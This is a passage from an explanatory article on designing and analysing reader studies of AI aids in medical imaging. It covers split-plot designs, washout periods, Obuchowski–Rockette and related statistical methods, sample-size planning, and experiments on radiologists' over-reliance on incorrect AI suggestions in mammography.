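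Several readings of the same case partly repeat each other. If a tumour is almost invisible, the first few readers to miss it have already shown how hard it is to see. A twelfth reading adds little, and researchers would learn more from a new case.

The table compares three ways of using 12 readers. The hours are based on the pace in Evans and colleagues' laboratory session, about 100 cases in three hours. The last column gives rough estimates for a study in which half the cases are diseased, assuming that the largest design would measure the change in AUC to within 0.040. These estimates use the variation between readers and cases implied by a comparison of designs in Obuchowski, Gallas and Hillis (2012), *Multi-reader ROC studies with split-plot designs*.

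| Design | Cases | Readings per reader | Total readings | Hours per reader | Margin of error for change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | 200 | 400 | 4,800 | 12 | ±0.040 |
| Split-plot: four blocks of 50 cases, three readers each | 200 | 100 | 1,200 | 3 | ±0.046 |
| Fully crossed with fewer cases | 50 | 100 | 1,200 | 3 | ±0.060 |

The split-plot design saves three-quarters of the work and widens the margin by about 15%. Cutting the number of cases instead saves the same amount of work but widens the margin by half. The increase depends on how much readers differ in their response to the AI. Only adding readers reduces the uncertainty from those differences, so when they are large, extra readings by the same people narrow the margin only slightly. If all readers responded alike, the split-plot margin would be about a third wider than the fully crossed one.

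In Obuchowski and colleagues' comparison, a study with six readers and 120 patients needed 1,440 readings when fully crossed and 720 when split into two blocks. Splitting the study raised the variance by 16%, which makes the margin of error about 8% wider.

The extra cases can be expensive, because each one needs a confirmed diagnosis. *Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies* (Chen, Gong and Gallas, 2018) describes a trade-off between the cost of collecting cases and the cost of having readers judge them. VIPER's low-prevalence study had 80 cancers, of which each reader saw 20. Gallas estimates a standard error of 0.023 for its AUC, compared with 0.041 for a fully crossed study with 30 cancers, even though each reader in the crossed study would have judged about twice as many cases. To get this better precision, VIPER had to find 50 more cancers.

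As rules of thumb, Gallas suggests at least three readers per case, and at least 20 diseased and 20 healthy cases per reader. The four-block design in the table just meets these minimums when half the cases are diseased. If only a fifth were diseased, each reader would see 10 diseased cases, too few to estimate that reader's performance.

Researchers should assign both readers and cases to blocks at random. If one hospital's specialists all read that hospital's easiest cases, high accuracy could come from either the readers' skill or the easy cases. As a check, researchers can compare the AI-alone accuracy in each block, since a large difference suggests that the blocks are not equally difficult.

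### Reading in one session or two

In *sequential reading*, a reader answers without the AI, then immediately sees its output and gives a final answer. In *independent reading*, the reader answers with and without the AI in separate sessions. The interval between sessions, called a *washout*, is meant to let memory of the cases fade.

The FDA matches the choice between sequential reading and separate sessions to how clinicians will use the software. If they will look at its marks only after forming their own opinion, sequential reading is realistic. It also needs only one session and reduces the random variation from reading the same image on different days. If the marks will be visible from the start, the readings with and without the software should be in separate sessions.

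Sequential reading has two weaknesses. Readers have had more time with the image when they give the AI-assisted answer, and a second look might have found a missed tumour without AI. The chest X-ray study described earlier used a sequential design, so some of the general physicians' 13-point gain may have come from looking twice. Readers may also be careless with the first answer because they know help is coming. The FDA suggests randomly choosing some cases that readers will judge only without the AI, and telling them which ones after they give their first answer. Very short first readings suggest that readers are waiting for the AI.

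Having readers judge each case in two separate sessions, one with the AI and one without, avoids the immediate second look, but researchers need to balance the order. In a *cross-over*, readers judge half the cases without the AI first and the other half with it first. Suppose the AI raises sensitivity by 8 points, and practice or memory raises it by 4 points in the second session. The measured gain from the AI would be 12 points for cases read without it first and 4 points for cases read with it first, which averages to the true gain of 8.

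| Cases | First session | Second session | Apparent gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 70% without AI | 82% with AI | 12 points |
| Set B | 78% with AI | 74% without AI | 4 points |
| Average | | | 8 points |

A study that put all the cases in set A's order would report 12 points instead of 8. The cross-over removes this error as long as the second session helps equally with and without the AI. That assumption fails if readers remember the AI's marks from the first session and use them when reading without it in the second. If it holds, readers' average accuracy across both sessions should be the same for the two sets, as it is here at 76%. A clearly higher average for set B suggests that readers remembered the marks.

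The FDA recommends a washout of at least four weeks and asks for supporting data for any other interval. VIPER's shortest washout was 27 days and its median was 50. Zhao and colleagues found washouts from one week to six months, although their table also lists a study with a gap of 2 to 6 hours. Four studies had no washout because readers revised their answers as soon as they saw the AI's output, and four more did not report how they dealt with readers' memory of the cases.

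There is little evidence that readers remember cases. In Evans and colleagues' experiment, radiologists did not report remembering the inserted mammograms, and leaving out the cases they had seen before did not change the pattern. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, had five readers judge the same 200 mammograms twice. Median sensitivity was 70% and median specificity 82% both times. This doesn't rule out memory, because a reader who remembered and repeated earlier answers would also be equally accurate both times.

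Researchers can avoid the problem altogether by never showing a reader the same case twice. Two of the studies Zhao and colleagues reviewed did this by random assignment. But a reader's results with and without AI then come from different cases, so differences in their difficulty add noise.

### Order, training and endpoint

Each reader should see the cases in a different random order. Otherwise, all readers will judge the same cases last, when they are tired, and those cases will look harder than they are. The FDA also suggests a *Latin square*, a grid that puts each set of cases in each position equally often across readers. If accuracy or reading time falls steadily through a session, the session is probably too long.

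Training should cover what the AI can and can't detect, how to use it, and how to record answers, with practice cases that don't appear in the test. Readers may ignore a useful tool if they get too little training, or use it unusually well if they get much more than a customer would. If assisted accuracy is still rising halfway through the study, readers are still learning the tool on cases meant to measure how well they perform with it.

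Readers also need to practice using the rating scale, since clinicians don't normally use one. VIPER's readers first decided whether to call a woman back and then rated their suspicion on a 202-point scale. Gallas advises researchers to tell readers that the aim is to rank patients rather than to give true probabilities, and that nobody is evaluating the readers themselves.

Researchers should choose the *endpoint*, the main measure for judging the AI, before the first reading. Otherwise, they could calculate several measures and report whichever improved most, so a published endpoint that differs from the one in the study plan is a warning sign. The FDA generally recommends an ROC measure as the main endpoint, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary ones. It also asks companies to set the rules for scoring an answer in advance. Suppose a woman has a tumour in her left breast and a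 reader calls her back because of a harmless shadow in the right. The reader is correct if the endpoint counts patients, because the woman did need further tests, but wrong if it counts tumours. AI marks could change the two scores by different amounts.

Investigators also have to fix the comparison in advance. The most relevant comparison, according to the FDA, is generally the same kind of reading without the software, but for software that acts as a second reader, the agency also accepts a comparison with a second clinician. This is a harder test because it measures the software's help against that of another trained reader.

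### The laboratory effect

Readers in most of these studies know that no patient depends on their answers. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had once read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. The radiologists performed significantly better and differed less from one another in the clinic than in the laboratory.

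A later study by Soh and colleagues found the opposite tendency. Ten expert readers in Australia reread about 200 mammograms they had read in the clinic over the previous five years. Accuracy tended to be higher in the test than in the original clinical reading, mostly because sensitivity seemed to rise, although the rise was not statistically significant. Soh and colleagues suggest that Gur's radiologists did better in the clinic because they had computer-aided detection there but not in the laboratory.

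The Australian result has its own weakness, because the researchers chose the cases so that most readers had originally missed about half of the cancers. People who look again at cancers selected because they missed them will usually find some, even if nothing else has changed. The size and direction of any laboratory effect are therefore uncertain.

Agreement between the two settings is better established. On a scale from 0 to 1, the readers' test decisions agreed with their clinical ones at 0.72 to 0.73 when they could see the woman's earlier mammograms, as they could at work, and at 0.69 when they could not. Other readers who judged the same cases twice under identical conditions agreed with themselves at only 0.77, so the test with earlier mammograms came close to the limit set by readers' own inconsistency. Where the test takes place may matter little. In *Radiologist Self-training*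 (2022), 335 radiologists read test sets either at workshops or at their own clinics, and their results did not differ significantly overall, though they knew in both places that it was a test.

Researchers can reduce the laboratory effect by giving readers the earlier scans, patient history and display they would have at work. Any remaining effect cancels out of the comparison if it changes assisted and unassisted reading equally. But it may not, because a reader with no queue of patients can check every AI mark carefully, while a busy reader may dismiss many at once. Early mammography software, for instance, did well in reader studies but showed no benefit in practice.

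### What 34 cancer-imaging studies found

Zhao and colleagues could pool sensitivity and specificity from 23 of their 34 studies.

| | Without AI (95% interval) | With AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 67% (58–74%) | 79% (71–88%) |
| Specificity | 82% (75–88%) | 87% (82–91%) |

Readers caught 12 more cancers in every 100 with AI than without it, and raised 5 fewer false alarms in every 100 healthy cases. Zhao and colleagues describe the overall difference as not statistically significant. Their test was weak because they had to treat the results with and without AI as if they came from unrelated groups. In most studies the same people had read the same cases both ways, so an analysis of each reader's change would have been more precise. Only two studies reported intervals for the difference.

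The pooled figures may still overstate the benefit of AI. There were concerns about bias in half of the 34 studies, and serious ones in four. Most were about the order of reading, since the AI-assisted reading often came second and gained from any memory or practice. Leaving out the seven pooled studies that had no washout or did not explain their order barely changed the gains, which were 13 points in sensitivity and 6 in specificity, so immediate rereading doesn't explain the improvement. But a washout alone would not remove a practice effect from the remaining studies if the AI-assisted session still came second.

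The choice of cases may have mattered more. In one study of oesophageal cancer, 52 of the 100 scans showed cancers that every radiologist at the hospital had originally missed. The readers scored well below the range Zhao and colleagues expected from the other studies when unaided, and within it when they used AI. Any tool that flagged something in those 52 scans would have looked impressive, because the researchers had selected them for cancers that radiologists had missed. A fairer test would have included cancers that radiologists had caught, where the AI could only confirm what they had found or lead them to dismiss it.

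## Analysing a reader study and choosing its size

A reader study produces many readings from relatively few people and cases. In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, 18 radiologists each read 360 three-dimensional breast scans twice, once with AI and once without. That makes 12,960 readings, but the precision of the result depends mainly on the number of radiologists and the number of cases.

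Suppose 12 readers look at the same 100 cancers and catch 80% of them on average. An analyst who treats the 1,200 readings as independent will report a margin of error of 2.3 percentage points. But if all 12 readers miss the same 20 cancers, the last 11 readers add no information, and the margin is 7.8 points, the same as for 100 independent readings. Real readers fall between these two cases. If the correlation between two readers' results on the same cancer is 0.4, the 1,200 readings give as much information as about 220 independent ones, and the margin is 5.3 points.

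That calculation assumes the readers are equally skilled. In practice, one reader may miss more cancers than another throughout the study, so readings by the same person also resemble each other. *Docs are ROCs*, a 2020 paper on estimating average human performance, criticises researchers who pool sensitivity and specificity separately for almost always calculating the intervals from the number of cases and ignoring the number of readers. The usual remedy is to treat both the readers and the cases as random samples from larger populations, as Wen and Gallas (2023) describe in *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs*.

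### The Obuchowski–Rockette model

An AUC raises a further difficulty. Standard statistical models for several sources of variation need a result for each case, but an AUC summarises a reader's ratings of the whole set. The statistician Stephen Hillis gives this as the reason why researchers cannot use an ordinary mixed model, and describes the Obuchowski–Rockette method as the standard approach. Obuchowski and Rockette published it in 1995. It starts from one AUC per reader per condition, so a study with five readers who work with and without AI comes down to ten numbers. The model for each of them is

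estimated accuracy of reader j under condition i = mean + condition effect + reader effect + reader-by-condition effect + error

The condition effect is how much AI changes accuracy on average, which is what the researchers want to know. The reader effect is higher for better readers. The reader-by-condition effect allows for AI helping some readers more than others. The error is the gap between a reader's measured AUC and the AUC the same reader would average over many sets of cases. It comes from which cases happen to be in the study and from the reader's own inconsistency, like that of Yerushalmy's specialist who disagreed with his earlier readings.

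These errors are correlated because everyone reads the same cases. If the sample happens to contain many faint tumours, every AUC in the study will be too low. The model describes the errors with their variance, σ²(error), and three *covariances*, which measure how much two errors tend to move together.

| | Errors of | Why they move together |
|---|---|---|
| Cov1 | The same reader under different conditions | The reader finds many of the same cases hard both times |
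| Cov2 | Different readers under the same condition | They face the same hard cases and, with AI, the same wrong marks |
| Cov3 | Different readers under different conditions | They face the same hard cases |

The model uses one value of Cov2 for both conditions. That assumption may not hold with an AI aid, since readers who all see the same marks could give more similar readings than they did without them.

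Researchers can now work out how precisely a study measures the effect of AI. For one reader, subtract the unassisted AUC from the assisted one. The mean and the reader effect cancel, because a good reader is good both times. The remaining variation comes from two reader-by-condition effects and two errors, so the variance of one reader's difference is

2 × [σ²(reader-by-condition) + σ²(error) − Cov1]

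Cov1 reduces the variance because bad luck that lowers both of a reader's AUCs disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Two readers' differences also move together. Their covariance includes Cov2 twice, for the two assisted errors and the two unassisted ones, and subtracts Cov3 twice, for the two mixed pairs. It is therefore 2 × (Cov2 − Cov3). The variance of an average of J differences is the variance of one of them plus (J − 1) times their covariance, all divided by J:

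variance of the average difference = (2/J) × [σ²(reader-by-condition) + σ²(error) − Cov1 + (J − 1) × (Cov2 − Cov3)]

Its square root is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the study's estimate and the true difference.

### More readers or more cases?

Consider an invented study with 100 cases in which σ²(reader-by-condition) is 0.0004, σ²(error) is 0.0016, Cov1 and Cov2 are both 0.0008, and Cov3 is 0.0006. With five readers, the variance is

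(2/5) × [0.0004 + 0.0016 − 0.0008 + 4 × (0.0008 − 0.0006)] = 0.4 × 0.0020 = 0.0008

and the standard error is about 0.028. With 20 readers it falls to 0.022. The researchers could get the same improvement by keeping the five readers and doubling the cases to 200, which halves the error variance and all three covariances. The 20 readers would make 4,000 readings and the five readers only 2,000.

Adding readers never brings the standard error below 0.02 in this example. Every new reader looks at the same 100 cases, so as J grows, the variance approaches 2 × (Cov2 − Cov3), or 0.0004. Adding cases also helps only up to a point. With five readers and unlimited cases, the standard error would still be 0.013, because AI helps some readers more than others and five is a small sample.

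How soon extra readers stop helping depends on the gap between Cov2 and Cov3. In the example, the gap is 12.5% of the error variance. With no gap, 20 readers would have brought the standard error down to 0.011. The gap was 13% in a study of aorta scans discussed below, but close to zero in 20 comparisons that Hillis and Schartz (2018) cite in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*. Those comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, since they all used the same 529 cases and each used one of two groups of six readers.

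An analyst who ignored both the correlations and the differences between readers would calculate a standard error of 0.025 for the five-reader study. This is nearly right because the analyst has left out both the covariance that lowers the standard error (Cov1) and the sources of variation that raise it, and these mistakes happen to offset each other. With 20 readers, the same shortcut gives 0.013 instead of 0.022, so the reported interval would be about 60% as wide as it should be.

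### Confidence intervals and power

Suppose the study with five readers and 100 cases finds that AI raises the average AUC from 0.80 to 0.85. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 0.05 plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. The multiple is 1.96 in a very large study, but it must be larger in a study this small because five readers give only a rough estimate of how much readers vary.

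The multiple depends on the *degrees of freedom*, roughly the amount of independent information behind the estimate of the variance. Hillis's formula divides the whole square bracket in the variance formula, here 0.0020, by what remains after subtracting J × (Cov2 − Cov3), here 0.0010. It then squares the ratio and multiplies by J − 1, which gives 2² × 4 = 16 degrees of freedom and a multiple of 2.12. The interval is therefore 0.05 ± 0.06, or −0.01 to 0.11. The data are consistent with anything from a slight loss of accuracy to a gain twice as large as the one observed.

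*Power* is the chance that a study will find a significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually want at least 80%. If AI does raise the AUC by 0.05, this study has only 38% power, so it will probably miss the effect. The table compares this study with larger versions.

| Readers | Cases | Total readings | Standard error | 95% margin | Power to detect a gain of 0.05 |
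|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.028 | ±0.060 | 38% |
| 20 | 100 | 4,000 | 0.022 | ±0.044 | 61% |
| 5 | 200 | 2,000 | 0.022 | ±0.048 | 55% |
| 5 | 500 | 5,000 | 0.017 | ±0.039 | 73% |
| 10 | 250 | 5,000 | 0.017 | ±0.034 | 82% |

The last two designs have the same standard error and the same number of readings, but the one with ten readers is the better choice if the researchers can recruit that many. Ten readers give a more reliable estimate of how much readers vary than five do, and the multiple falls from 2.32 to 2.01. The ten-reader design also needs half as many confirmed cases.

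Power is useful for planning a study, but not for interpreting its results. Hillis and Schartz recommend reporting the interval once a study is finished, and quote two other statisticians who say that power calculations at that stage "yield no additional insights". The interval of the five-reader study above includes both zero and gains large enough to matter, so the study doesn't show whether the aid is worth having.

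### Random readers and fixed readers

The analysis so far assumes that the readers are a random sample of all the people who might use the AI. An analyst can instead treat them as *fixed*, which limits the conclusion to the people who took part. The reader-by-condition variance then drops out of the formula, because the analysis no longer estimates how much other readers would gain.

Hillis and Schartz illustrate the choice with an older study by Van Dyke, in which five radiologists looked for tears in the wall of the aorta using two kinds of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Of the 114 patients, 45 had a tear. The average AUC was 0.941 with one kind of scan and 0.897 with the other. The table shows the 95% interval for the difference under three analyses. Hillis and Schartz report the first interval, and the other two are calculated from their variance estimates. The last column shows how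 many cases a new study with five readers would need for 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05 in AUC.

| Analysis | Who the conclusion covers | 95% interval | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random readers, random cases | Similar readers and similar patients | −0.0004 to 0.088 | 213 |
| Fixed readers, random cases | These five readers and similar patients | 0.007 to 0.080 | 126 |
| Random readers, fixed cases | Similar readers and these patients only | 0.003 to 0.085 | 166 |

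The ten AUCs are the same in every row. The difference is not significant if the researchers want to generalise to both other radiologists and other patients, but it is significant if they generalise to only one of these groups. Planning the new study with fixed readers would require 87 fewer cases, but the results would apply only to the five radiologists studied.

Treating readers as fixed may be enough for a hospital with five radiologists who will all use the new scan, but not for a company that wants to sell the scanner to other hospitals or a regulator deciding whether to allow the sale. Treating cases as fixed makes sense less often. Hillis and Schartz suggest it when the full analysis isn't feasible, for example to gain statistical power on a secondary question such as whether trainees did worse than qualified radiologists on the cases in the study.

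Hillis and Schartz recommend a random-reader analysis only with four or more readers, and preferably more than four. With fewer, they would treat the readers as fixed and present the result as a first step. The typical study in Zhao and colleagues' review of cancer imaging has five or six readers, just above this minimum. Hillis and Schartz also complain that published papers too often don't say which population their conclusions cover. Anyone who finds a narrow interval in a study with three or four radiologists should check whether the analysts treated them as fixed or random.

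Treating readers as random in the analysis doesn't make them representative. If they are all volunteers from one hospital, the confidence interval doesn't account for any difference between them and other readers.

### Three methods of analysis

The *Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz* method, from 1992, is slightly older than the Obuchowski–Rockette method. It makes up for the lack of a result for each case by constructing one. The analyst calculates a reader's AUC with all the cases, then again with one case left out. With c cases, the *pseudovalue* for the omitted case is c times the full AUC minus (c − 1) times the AUC without that case.

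Suppose a reader has an AUC of 0.85 on 50 scans with tumours and 50 without. The reader rates one obvious tumour above every clear scan. Removing that tumour's scan lowers the AUC to 0.847, so the scan's pseudovalue is 100 × 0.85 − 99 × 0.847, or about 1.15. The reader rates a fainter tumour above only half of the clear scans. Removing that scan raises the AUC to 0.857 and gives a pseudovalue of 0.14. Pseudovalues show roughly how much each case contributed to the reader's score. The analyst then runs an ordinary analysis of variance on the pseudovalues, with condition, reader and case as factors.

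This analysis wrongly treats pseudovalues as independent measurements, when each one is computed from the whole set of ratings. *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*, a chapter from an online textbook, reports Hillis's view that the method works but lacks firm statistical foundations. The chapter adds that it works only for the *empirical AUC*, which is calculated by counting pairs of cases. *Recent developments in the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz (DBM) procedure for multireader ROC study analysis*, by Hillis and Berbaum, describes several corrections. One adjusts the pseudovalues so that they average to the reader's actual AUC, because the original version could produce accuracy estimates outside the possible range.

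The Obuchowski–Rockette method uses no pseudovalues in its model and works for any measure of a reader's accuracy, including sensitivity and specificity. It assumes that reader effects and errors are normally distributed and that the three covariances are enough to describe how the errors are related. Analysts have to estimate those covariances, often by leaving out one case at a time or repeatedly resampling the cases.

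The original method was far too cautious. It used only J − 1 degrees of freedom when comparing two conditions, which in the five-reader example would widen the margin from 0.060 to 0.079. The textbook chapter describes 2,000 simulated studies in which the two conditions were equally accurate. A sound test would have found a difference in about 100 of them by chance, but the original test found none. Robert Wagner remarked in about 2001 that sample-size tables based on the method called for so many readers and cases that he doubted anyone could run a practical study. With Hillis's degrees of freedom, the test produced false positives in the simulations at the intended rate of 5%. Hillis also set Cov2 − Cov3 to zero whenever its estimate is negative, because a negative value makes no sense in the model and could make the whole variance negative.

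*U-statistic* methods, which Gallas developed for reader studies, work directly with pairs of cases. An empirical AUC is an average over every pair of one diseased and one healthy case, like the 24 pairs of scans counted earlier. Its variance depends on how often two pairs are both ranked correctly when they share a reader, a diseased case or a healthy case, and the analyst can estimate these frequencies from the ratings. The analyst need not assume that reader effects follow a normal distribution. These methods also account for diseased and healthy cases separately, so researchers can plan a study with a different mix from the one in their pilot. However, they work only for measures that are averages of this kind.

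The three methods often agree. *A comparison of the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette methods* (Hillis, Obuchowski and colleagues, 2005) showed that the two give identical results if the analyst uses the same accuracy measure, covariance estimation method and degrees of freedom. The choice between them then depends mainly on software. *Relationship between Obuchowski-Rockette-Hillis and Gallas methods* (Hillis, 2022) extended the comparison to U-statistics. A recent version of the Obuchowski–Rockette method produces the same variance as Gallas's method before either applies a rule against negative values, but the two differ in that rule and in their degrees of freedom. For split-plot studies, *Multi-reader ROC studies with split-plot designs* found almost no difference in power between U-statistics and two versions of the Obuchowski–Rockette approach.

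Hillis's constraint against negative variance estimates matters most when an aid has no effect. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* describes simulations in which the two conditions were identical, as they would be if readers ignored the AI. With 25 diseased and 25 healthy cases, the unconstrained variance estimate was negative in about 10% of simulated studies with three readers and about 1% with ten. A negative estimate leaves the analyst with no valid test. The constraint prevented this every time and kept the test's false-positive rate between 4% and 6%.

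Sensitivity and specificity can be analysed with a simpler method, because each reading is either right or wrong and so every case has its own result. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used the Obuchowski–Rockette method for the AUC and mixed models for sensitivity, specificity and overall accuracy. It found a modest improvement in AUC but no significant change in accuracy. These results are compatible, since readers can rank patients a little better without making noticeably better decisions.

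### Planning the size of a study

The size of a study depends first on the smallest difference worth detecting. Hillis and Schartz advise researchers to begin with the smallest improvement that would matter to patients, work out how many readers and cases are needed to detect it, and compromise only if they can't afford that many. The design above with ten readers and 250 cases has 82% power to detect a gain of 0.05, but only about 41% for a gain of 0.03. Researchers who think a gain of 0.03 matters should seek funding for a larger study. Planning around the difference seen in a small pilot is also risky, because the new study will have too little power if the true difference is smaller.

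To choose the size of a non-inferiority study, researchers add the margin to the difference they expect. If a new method is truly better by 0.02 and the margin is 0.03, the study needs as many cases as one designed to detect a difference of 0.05. If the new method is only as good as the old one, which is often all people hope for from software that saves time, the calculation uses 0.03 alone. With that difference and the variances from the aorta study, five readers could not reach 80% power with any number of cases.

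The best source for the variances is a pilot study or an earlier study of similar readers and cases. If a pilot had 100 cases and the main study will have 250, the researchers multiply the error variance and the covariances by 100/250. They leave the reader-by-condition variance unchanged because it describes the readers. This scaling works only if both studies have the same proportion of diseased cases. Hillis and Schartz used the aorta study as a pilot to calculate which designs give 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05 when both readers and cases are treated as random.

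| Readers | Cases | Total readings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 | More than 12,000 |
| 5 | 213 | 2,130 |
| 6 | 170 | 2,040 |
| 7 | 148 | 2,072 |
| 8 | 134 | 2,144 |

With five or more readers, the total number of readings needed barely changes, so researchers can choose the design that best uses the readers and confirmed cases they can find. Three readers are too few, however many cases there are. If each condition has its own readers, the study needs 20 people, ten per condition, to match the power of eight people who read under both conditions, with about the same number of cases.

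*Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) used a pilot to plan its sample size. The study compares a computer model with human readers at telling whether an MRI image shows one object or two. In the pilot, the proportion of correct answers differed by 0.053 between the model and the readers. Only four readers were available, for a limited time, so the researchers gave each a separate set of cases. To show that the model and the readers performed similarly, each reader would need to read at least 160 cases in every scenario, for a total of 640.

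Without a pilot, researchers have to guess, and the reader-by-condition variance is the hardest value to guess. It equals half the variance of readers' true gains. If the average gain is 0.05, a value of 0.0004, as in the invented study, means that about 95% of readers have true gains between −0.005 and 0.105. Someone who expects readers to benefit more evenly can use a lower value. Published values can help, but few papers report them and some are wrong. In 14 of the 20 comparisons mentioned above, the reader-by-condition variance was greater than 0.125, which is impossible if every reader does at least as well as guessing. Hillis and Schartz suspect that the researchers forgot to divide by the 529 cases.

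*Sample size tables for computer-aided detection studies*, by Obuchowski and Hillis, provides ready-made sample size estimates for studies of software that marks suspicious areas. They suggest using the tables to check whether a study is feasible, then calculating its actual size from pilot data. Hillis and Schartz's program is free, and so is *iMRMC* from DIDSR, the FDA division responsible for research on imaging and software. *iMRMC* uses Gallas's method to analyse and plan studies. The version for the statistical language R, the R Project's *iMRMC* package, also accepts studies in which some readers skipped some cases.

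## Measuring how people respond to correct and incorrect AI advice

An AI aid can raise people's average accuracy while leading them into errors they would not have made alone. Suppose 20 readers judge the same 50 scans as cancer or clear, first alone and then with an AI's opinion. The AI is wrong on 10 of the scans. The readers are right 73% of the time before they see its opinion and 78% afterwards. That 5-point gain is the net result of 114 wrong answers becoming right and 64 right answers becoming wrong, out of 1,000.

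| Answer before and after advice | AI right (800 readings) | AI wrong (200 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 588 | 78 |
| Wrong, then right | 110 | 4 |
| Right, then wrong | 12 | 52 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 90 | 66 |

Researchers build this table by recording each person's answer before and after the advice and sorting the cases by whether the AI was right. The last two rows give the conditional rates in the assisted-error identity. Readers' final answers are wrong in 118 of the 200 readings where the AI is wrong (59%) and in 102 of the 800 where it is right (13%).

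*Over-reliance* means following AI advice that is wrong. In 130 of the readings where the AI was wrong, readers were right before seeing the advice. They gave up the right answer in 52 of these, an over-reliance rate of 40%. The 59% figure would overstate the AI's influence, because it includes 66 readings that were already wrong before readers saw the advice. *Under-reliance* means not using AI advice that is right. In 200 of the readings where the AI was right, readers were wrong before seeing the advice. They kept a wrong answer in 90 of these, an under-reliance rate of 45%.

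Readers also abandoned a right answer in 12 of the 600 readings (2%) in which the AI agreed with it. This rate roughly indicates how often people change their minds simply because someone asks them again.

If a question has more than two possible answers, researchers should also record whether the final answer matches the AI's, since someone can reject wrong advice and still be wrong. Confidence is worth recording too, because the table above would show no change when people change only their confidence. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) compares radiology residents' judgments of mammograms before and after they saw an AI's output. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

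Asking people for a first answer may affect the result, because they may defend an answer they have committed to. Researchers can instead collect the two answers in separate sessions. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, used both methods. They had 35 radiologists judge 50 patients' chest X-rays without AI and then again with it, while 33 others judged 60 patients in four sessions at least two weeks apart. In the second group, radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's estimates when they could see them, but not when they had seen them only in an earlier session, which suggests that the gap between sessions was long enough for the earlier AI estimates to stop influencing them.

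### Including enough AI errors

Ordinary samples contain few AI errors, so researchers often add more. If the AI is expected to make about 10 errors in 200 cases, the actual number could range from 4 to 16 by chance alone. Suppose 12 readers judge every case and follow wrong advice about half the time. If their responses to the same case have a correlation of 0.4, a study with 10 errors can estimate that rate to within 21 percentage points. With 40 errors, the margin shrinks to 10 points.

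Weighting the results to match the AI's normal error rate can greatly change its apparent benefit. In the table above, the AI was wrong in 20% of readings. If it is wrong in only 5% of cases in the clinic, the weighted accuracy is 74.5% without AI and 84.9% with it, a gain of about 10 points, which is twice the unweighted gain. Among 1,000 ordinary readings, correct advice would fix about 131 wrong answers, and wrong advice would change 13 right answers to wrong ones.

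False alarms far outnumber missed cancers in ordinary screening, so a study with equal numbers of each needs to weight them separately to estimate an overall error rate. Otherwise, missed cancers count for far too much.

The extra errors may reduce people's trust in the AI, and weighting cannot correct for this. To check, researchers can randomly assign some participants to a version with the normal error rate and compare how often the two groups follow correct advice on the same cases. This comparison needs relatively few participants because both versions give plenty of correct advice. Researchers can also check whether participants follow advice less often as the session goes on, and ask them afterwards how accurate they thought the AI was. Waiting until the end to reveal the right answers helps limit any loss of trust.

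### Planted errors and real errors

Researchers can plant errors by replacing the AI's output with wrong advice, or collect cases where a real AI failed. In the best-known experiment with planted errors, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues told 27 radiologists that an AI was suggesting a score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

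| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had an AI suggestion for every mammogram, so the difference between the columns combines the gain from right suggestions with the loss from wrong ones. If the inexperienced group would have scored 65% without AI, they gained about 15 points from right suggestions and lost about 45 from wrong ones. If they would have scored 45%, the gain was about 35 points and the loss about 25. Including a group without AI would have made it possible to measure the gain and loss separately.

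*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice. The AI was simulated, and it gave ten correct suggestions at the start and then erred on 30% of cases. The early correct suggestions probably made the radiologists trust it more, and the later errors may have made them trust it less, so the direction of the overall bias is unclear.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues planted subtler errors, shifting the AI's recommendation by one category in 30% of cases. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps showing which parts of the image most influenced its output. When the radiologists saw the AI's advice before deciding, they followed the altered recommendation in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When they decided first,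 they changed a correct answer to match the altered recommendation in 61 of 180 (34%).

The second rate probably understates over-reliance, because the 180 readings appear to include some that were wrong from the start. If the radiologists' first answers were right 86% of the time, as they were on the unaltered cases, the rate among correct first answers was about 39%. At either rate, making radiologists commit to an answer first gave them little protection. Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before looking at the AI's. That may be sensible for other reasons, but his experiment is only weak evidence for it.

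With heatmaps, both rates fell to about 17–18%. But the heatmap session came last, so practice with the AI may explain part of the fall. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the odds of following wrong advice fell by 62% when calculated from the raw counts but by 44% in the researchers' adjusted estimate.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested readers on real AI errors, using 60 mammograms on which a commercial AI had missed 14 cancers and raised 14 false alarms. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged the mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from 10 cancers to between 5 and 6.

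The readers did better with AI even on the women for whom it raised false alarms. They correctly cleared 21% of these women without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman's mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false alarm without AI and only two did with it. The AI had given its marks on that mammogram low scores, between 10% and 35%, which may have reassured the readers.

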